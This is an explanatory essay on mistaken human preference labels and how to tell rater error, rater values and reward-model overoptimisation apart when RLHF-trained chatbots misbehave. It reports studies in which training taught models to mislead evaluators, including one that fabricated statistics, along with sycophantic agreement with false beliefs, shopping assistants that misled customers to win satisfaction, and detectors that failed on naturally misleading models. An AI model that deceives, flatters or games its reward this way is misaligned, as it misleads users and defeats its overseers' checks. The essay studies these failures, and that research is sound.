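Weighting can't correct a sample when the researcher doesn't know how likely each label was to be included. Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied 500 sentence pairs from a collection limited to items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In 37.6% of the pairs, annotators identified at least one error made by their own group. That is the rate for disputed items, and the rate for ordinary ones could be far lower.

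### Mistakes that survive a majority vote

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and use the majority. Whether this removes mistakes depends on who makes them and where.

A debriefing study should report how many raters reverse on each pair as well as the overall reversal rate, because the same share of mistaken labels can affect the majority label differently. Suppose five raters judge each of 100 pairs, and 100 of the 500 labels are mistakes. The majority is right on every pair if each pair has one mistaken label, but wrong on 20 pairs if all five raters are mistaken on the same 20. Both cases could produce the same overall reversal rate.

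Adding raters helps only if most of them would get the pair right.

| Chance that each rater makes the mistake | Three raters: majority wrong | Five raters: majority wrong | 101 raters: majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | Almost never |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |

If 60% of people miss a wrong dose in a friendly answer, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that when raters share a blind spot that makes them more likely to be wrong than right, some majority errors will remain no matter how many raters vote. If shared influences only add noise, the majority still approaches the truth, but more slowly.

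Quality checks can make a mistaken label look more reliable when the checkers share the rater's bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a rater who prefers the longer of two answers, though the shorter one is better. The platform asks a second and then a third judge to check the label, but both also favor longer answers and approve it. If the platform assumes that each judge is independent and right 80% of the time, three matching opinions make the label look 98% likely to be correct. But if all three judges are reacting to length, the second and third opinions add no evidence to the first.

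Yang and colleagues prove that repeated checks of this kind can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They propose tracking how likely a shared bias is and switching to a different source of evidence when more checks can't determine whether the label is correct. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, their method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by a modest average of 4.65%, compared with a method that tracked bias and correctness separately. The proof that repeated agreement can mislead doesn't depend on these simulations.

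Since 1979, researchers have often used a method by Dawid and Skene to estimate rater errors without knowing the right answers. It infers each rater's reliability from patterns of agreement. As *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, such methods usually assume that raters err independently of one another, given the true answer. Without that assumption or outside evidence about accuracy, the data generally support only a range of estimates.

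Re-asking has the same limitation. A re-ask arm will catch some misclicks, but five raters who don't know the paracetamol limit can choose the answer with the overdose both times. The reveal gives them the information they lacked, so it can expose a mistake that measuring agreement would miss.

An influence can skew the labels even if it affects only some raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider whether stressful working conditions make raters favour comforting, validating answers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a fifth of labels come from raters under such conditions, and the stress raises their chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 percentage points. This shifts the average across all labels by 3 points, and a larger dataset won't remove the shift. A factual reveal might not expose this influence, since a stressed rater may know all the facts and still want comfort.

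### Separating the sources of variation

Chance slips, difficult pairs, and differences between raters all affect a reversal rate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for separating them. Their model describes how likely annotator i is to give the correct label to item j on occasion t (in this one formula, t is an occasion and not a reversal rate):

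Y* = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- Y* is the underlying tendency to give the correct label, which a standard formula converts into a probability.
- μ_j represents the true label of the item.
- β_j is the item's difficulty, which affects everyone.
- ρ_i is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as carelessness or a lack of expertise (a different quantity from the correlation ρ above).
- σ_ijt is situational noise, such as tiredness on one occasion.

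For subjective tasks, an added term, δ_ij, represents the annotator's own stable interpretation of the item. For example, two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either making a mistake.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on the sentence pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, using two definitions of error: a label that differed from the consensus, and a label that the annotator later rejected along with their own explanation for it.

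The two definitions of error gave very different results. When consensus was the standard, errors depended mostly on the item, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. When annotators judged their own work, errors depended heavily on the annotator and almost not at all on the item. An annotator one standard deviation above average in this tendency had more than three times the average odds of calling one of their own labels an error. Annotators even reported somewhat fewer of their own errors on ambiguous items, perhaps because they still found their original readings reasonable.

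With only four annotators, the study is too small to measure how much people in general differ, but its results suggest that a reversal rate may depend heavily on who is in the sample. A panel of unusually self-critical raters could make a dataset look full of mistakes. Chew and colleagues also caution that stable patterns of agreement between annotators don't necessarily reflect different but valid interpretations, since two people may agree because they use the same bad shortcut.

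The framework has no term for a fact that the rater doesn't know. If every rater misses the overdose in the paracetamol answer, the consensus is that answer A is better, so no labels count as errors under the first definition. If the raters later look again and stand by their choices, none count as errors under the second definition either.

A debriefing study can add the missing term by randomly choosing which exposed labels get a reveal and which are only re-asked. The difference between the two arms measures the effect of the reveal, separately from item difficulty and raters' usual habits. In the 2,000-label example, the odds of reversing are 72 to 48 after the reveal and 24 to 96 on re-asking. The reveal therefore multiplies the odds by six, although part of that effect may be compliance.

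The researcher can also let this effect vary by pair and by rater in the model. If it varies mainly by pair, some errors probably matter more to raters than others. If it varies mainly by rater, some people may care more about accuracy, trust the source more, or give in more easily. Giving the same raters a sham reveal on other pairs would help identify those who give in. Estimating this variation requires many raters who each judge many pairs, with several raters on every pair.

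## Using reversal rates to explain why a trained model misbehaves

Suppose a chatbot trained on preference labels keeps giving friendly answers with dangerous drug doses. The remedy depends on the cause. Raters may have missed the wrong doses, or noticed them and not minded. Or raters may dislike such answers, but the reward model that stands in for them during training scores them too highly. Reversal rates can help tell these explanations apart, provided the study uses the chatbot's own answers.

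### Three explanations and what each predicts

A researcher pairs flawed answers from the trained chatbot with sound answers to the same questions, and the reward model scores both. Raters similar to those who supplied the training labels choose between the answers, learn about the flaw, and choose again.

| Explanation | Reward model | Uninformed raters | Raters after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
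| Rater mistakes | Scores the flawed answer higher | Mostly pick the flawed answer | Mostly switch |
| Rater values | Scores the flawed answer higher | Mostly pick the flawed answer | Mostly keep their choice |
| Overoptimisation | Scores the flawed answer higher | Mostly reject the flawed answer | Have little to take back |

Overoptimisation can happen because a reward model only approximates its raters' judgments. It learns from a limited set of answers and will overrate some kinds of answer that were rare in that set. Training rewards the chatbot for high scores, so the chatbot tends to produce more of those answers. Better-informed raters would not help much with this problem. The developers could instead collect labels on the chatbot's new answers and retrain the reward model, or stop training the chatbot sooner.

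Real reward models overrate some features that people dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs and favoured the rewritten answers much more often than people did. For flattery, reward models and people favoured the rewritten answers about equally often.

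The labels may still have contributed to the jargon result. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in the pair contained any. The reward models may have learned a strong preference for jargon from this slight one.

### Reading the results

The following results are invented. The first column of figures shows the predicted share of raters, calculated from the reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

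| Flaw in the chatbot's answers | Predicted to pick the flawed answer | Uninformed raters who pick it | Of those, switch after the reveal | Of those, switch after a sham reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug doses in friendly answers | 75% | 72% | 80% | 20% |
| Praise for a business plan that will lose money | 70% | 68% | 25% | 20% |
| Legal errors in heavy jargon | 85% | 20% | 65% | 60% |
| Invented references | 88% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

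Rater mistakes explain the wrong doses, because the reward model predicts the raters' choices well and most raters reverse those choices for a good reason. The praise seems to reflect the raters' values, since the real correction leads hardly more of them to reverse their choices than a trivial one does. But some raters who kept their choices may have disbelieved the correction or defended their first verdict, so the researcher should follow up before attributing the praise to their values.

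The jargon is a case of overoptimisation, because the reward model predicts that 85% of raters will pick the flawed answer and only 20% do. The 65% reversal rate is misleading because it covers only that 20%. Many of them probably clicked the wrong button, and nearly as many switch after the sham reveal as after the real one.

The invented references have more than one cause. Out of 100 raters, the reward model predicts that 88 will pick the flawed answer, but only 60 do, so its prediction is 28 points too high. Of those 60, 30 switch after they are shown the truth. About 12 would have switched after a trivial criticism, so between 18 and 30 of the original choices were probably mistakes. The other 30 raters keep the flawed answer.

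Repairing the reward model would not be enough to stop the chatbot from inventing references, because an accurate model of uninformed raters would still predict that they prefer the flawed answer by 60 to 40. If raters learned about the invented references before choosing, only about 30% would pick that answer, assuming raters who first picked the sound answer would not switch. The developers should therefore inform the raters first and then retrain the reward model on the new labels.

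This arithmetic assumes that the reward model's predictions are accurate for ordinary answers. The researcher can check this by comparing predictions with choices on pairs written before the chatbot's training. If the reward model also predicts 88% on those pairs whenever the true share is 60%, the 28-point gap isn't a result of overoptimisation.

### When a fault in the set-up looks like rater error

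Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

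| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

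Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Where approval rose by 9.4 points, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8. After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. One model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

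The results look like rater mistakes, although nobody showed the evaluators their errors and asked them to judge again. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they probably weren't accepting wrong answers because they preferred them. People were fooled too, so this wasn't the kind of overoptimisation that people can detect.

An evaluator's mistake about the finished model doesn't prove that mistaken labels caused the model's behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found another possible cause. During training on the story questions, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't determine which option was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

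The model in training had a similar problem. It saw at most the first 482 tokens (roughly 350 words) of stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, it judged that more than 85% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. If a model can't find the right answer and gets no extra reward for giving it, training can teach it little besides how to persuade.

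Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original set-up kept the model from learning to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about what made the model misleading. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing story can't be the whole explanation, though they attribute the effect entirely to missing information. They also reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they haven't shown that people would no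 longer be fooled.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and that they had never directly rewarded deception. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. Imitating such people is reasonable, but the reward model had less information than a hurried reader, who can at least search the story for a quotation. The original paper also didn't mention that the reward model never saw the story.

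A debriefing study of the finished model's answers could easily have led to the wrong diagnosis in this case. Evaluators would have accepted many wrong answers, then changed their minds after seeing the decisive passage, which is the pattern expected from rater mistakes. A developer might then have given raters more time, while the reward model still had no access to the story. Before blaming raters, the researcher should check that the reward model receives everything the raters see and debrief a sample of the labels that trained it. If those labels were mostly sound, the problem arose after the labeling.

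### Why a small share of mistakes can matter

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this effect in chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. In the standard theory, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

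To keep the example simple, suppose that all answers agreeing with the user earn one reward and all answers correcting the user earn another. If a share p of raters prefers agreement, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the difference between the two rewards ln(p / (1 − p)). The odds that the trained chatbot agrees are then

odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^β

Say the chatbot agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training. If every rater knew the truth, 47% would still prefer agreement, perhaps because it seems kinder. Another 6% prefer agreement only because they don't know the belief is false.

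| Raters who prefer agreement | Chatbot agrees, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (everyone informed) | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| 53% (with six mistaken labels in every 100) | 22% | 45% | 73% |

Six mistaken labels in 100 are enough to reverse the direction of training, and stronger training widens the difference. The reversal happens only because raters were almost evenly divided. If 25% of informed raters preferred agreement, the same six mistakes would raise that share to 31%, and training would still teach the chatbot to correct the user.

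Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the user more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

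They didn't ask people to judge these replies, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the high scores came from the raters or from the reward models. But they suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. Raters may like a supportive tone even when they know the user is wrong, or they may hold the same false belief. Showing raters the truth after they judge could help distinguish between these reasons.

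#### Random mistakes and shared ones

Reward models can look much more tolerant of bad labels. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers after randomly swapping some of the labels. He measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The margin fell by half with 16.3% of labels swapped for the model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% swapped for the one with 2 billion.

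Ordinary accuracy tests showed little of the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at ranking test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by only 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The chosen answers were no better than random picks, yet the reward models' scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. He measured quality with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels, so the test doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

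It mattered a lot which labels were swapped. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the clearest preferences or the closest calls. Swapping the clear preferences changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while swapping the close calls changed it on 40%. Real mistakes may well be more common on close calls, since people contradict themselves more often when their preference is slight.

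A developer can't use these thresholds to work out how many mistaken labels are safe. Random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If 60% of raters prefer the sound answer and someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, 56% of the labels still favour it. But if a third of the raters who would have preferred the sound answer all miss the same flaw in the other answer, only 40% of the labels favour the sound one. Both cases have 20 wrong labels in every 100, but in the second the reward model learns to prefer the flawed answer.

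Mistakes that raters share are also harder to detect. Wu tested his reward models on labels he had not swapped, whereas a developer's test labels usually come from the same sort of raters as the training labels. If both groups overlook wrong doses in friendly answers, a reward model that favours those answers will score well on the test. By Wu's estimate, perhaps 10–15% of his labels were already wrong before he swapped any. Commercial reward models are also usually much larger than his and may be less affected by random noise.

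### Training on better-informed feedback

If mistaken labels cause the misbehaviour, replacing them with informed ones should reduce it. The best evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained shopping assistants on feedback given either right after a conversation or after a simulated purchase. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training labels for each kind of shopping or advice task.

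The results below are for one of the paper's models, with the standard method that uses a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Timing of the feedback | Satisfaction after training | Real benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A developer who compared the finished assistants by satisfaction alone would have picked the one that misled its customers. A simpler training method without a separate reward model gave similar results. The benefit was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with feedback given after the outcome.

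The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own, much smaller language model produced them. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation works because the assistant can't influence it. An assistant that makes a customer expect too much from a television can't change what the simulated customer finds after buying it.

Because the training methods were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that informed feedback can produce a more honest model. It is less direct evidence about relabelling after a reveal, because the simulated customers gave each label only once, already knowing the outcome. Real raters might keep a bad label out of pride or change a good one to please the researcher, and a reward model would learn from those labels too. The simulated customers also had fixed requirements, so they couldn't choose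 to forgive a flaw.

Relabelling would also cover only the part of a real dataset that has verifiable flaws. If developers correct labels only on topics that are easy to check, a chatbot might become accurate on those topics but remain merely persuasive on others. Researchers could test this directly by training one reward model on raters' first choices and another on the same raters' choices after a reveal, then comparing the resulting chatbots on both kinds of topic. A third reward model, trained on choices from a re-ask arm, would show how much of any improvement came just from asking raters twice.

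### When nobody knows the truth

All of these diagnoses require someone who knows what is wrong with the answer. If a model proposes a proof or a drug that no person can assess, raters will still have preferences, but researchers will have no fact to reveal and no way to tell which labels are exposed. The method is also less reliable when someone can assess the answer but the rater can't follow the correction. She has to take it on trust, so her reversal may reflect her faith in the researcher more than a mistake in her first choice.

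A researcher could record raters' preferences between two answers to an unsolved problem, then return to the raters when someone solves it. This keeps the whole design intact, but assumes that people judge solved and unsolved problems in similar ways, and the problems that get solved first are probably easier to judge. The solution could also take years, by which time the developers would have replaced the model. The researcher could check forecasts sooner, but would need many of them because a careful forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck.

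Planting flaws avoids the wait, but whoever plants one in a very difficult answer has to understand the answer well enough to be sure the change makes it worse. Planted flaws also have to resemble the ones a model produces on its own, and Wen and colleagues found a case where they didn't. They tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify faulty programs. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, which had become misleading through ordinary reward training. People who are good at finding planted flaws might do just as badly with natural ones.

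Other AI models can also look for flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* found that people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. However, a critic can only help with flaws that it can recognise and explain in a way that a rater can check. The paper reports signs that even large models could sometimes detect a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw. A critic trained on the same data as the model it checks may also have learned the same errors, so its failure to find a flaw would be weak evidence that an answer is sound.

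Finally, researchers could take questions that experts can still answer and measure how often raters pick flawed answers, and how often they reverse their judgments, as the questions get harder. If the share of mistaken labels rises steadily, researchers can reasonably expect a higher share on questions just too hard for experts to answer. Extending the trend much further assumes that nothing changes abruptly, as it might when raters can no longer follow the arguments at all.

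The trend may also shift when the model changes, even if the questions stay the same. In the story task, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after training than before, on questions that the model got wrong both times. Researchers would therefore have to measure the trend again for each new model, using that model's own answers.
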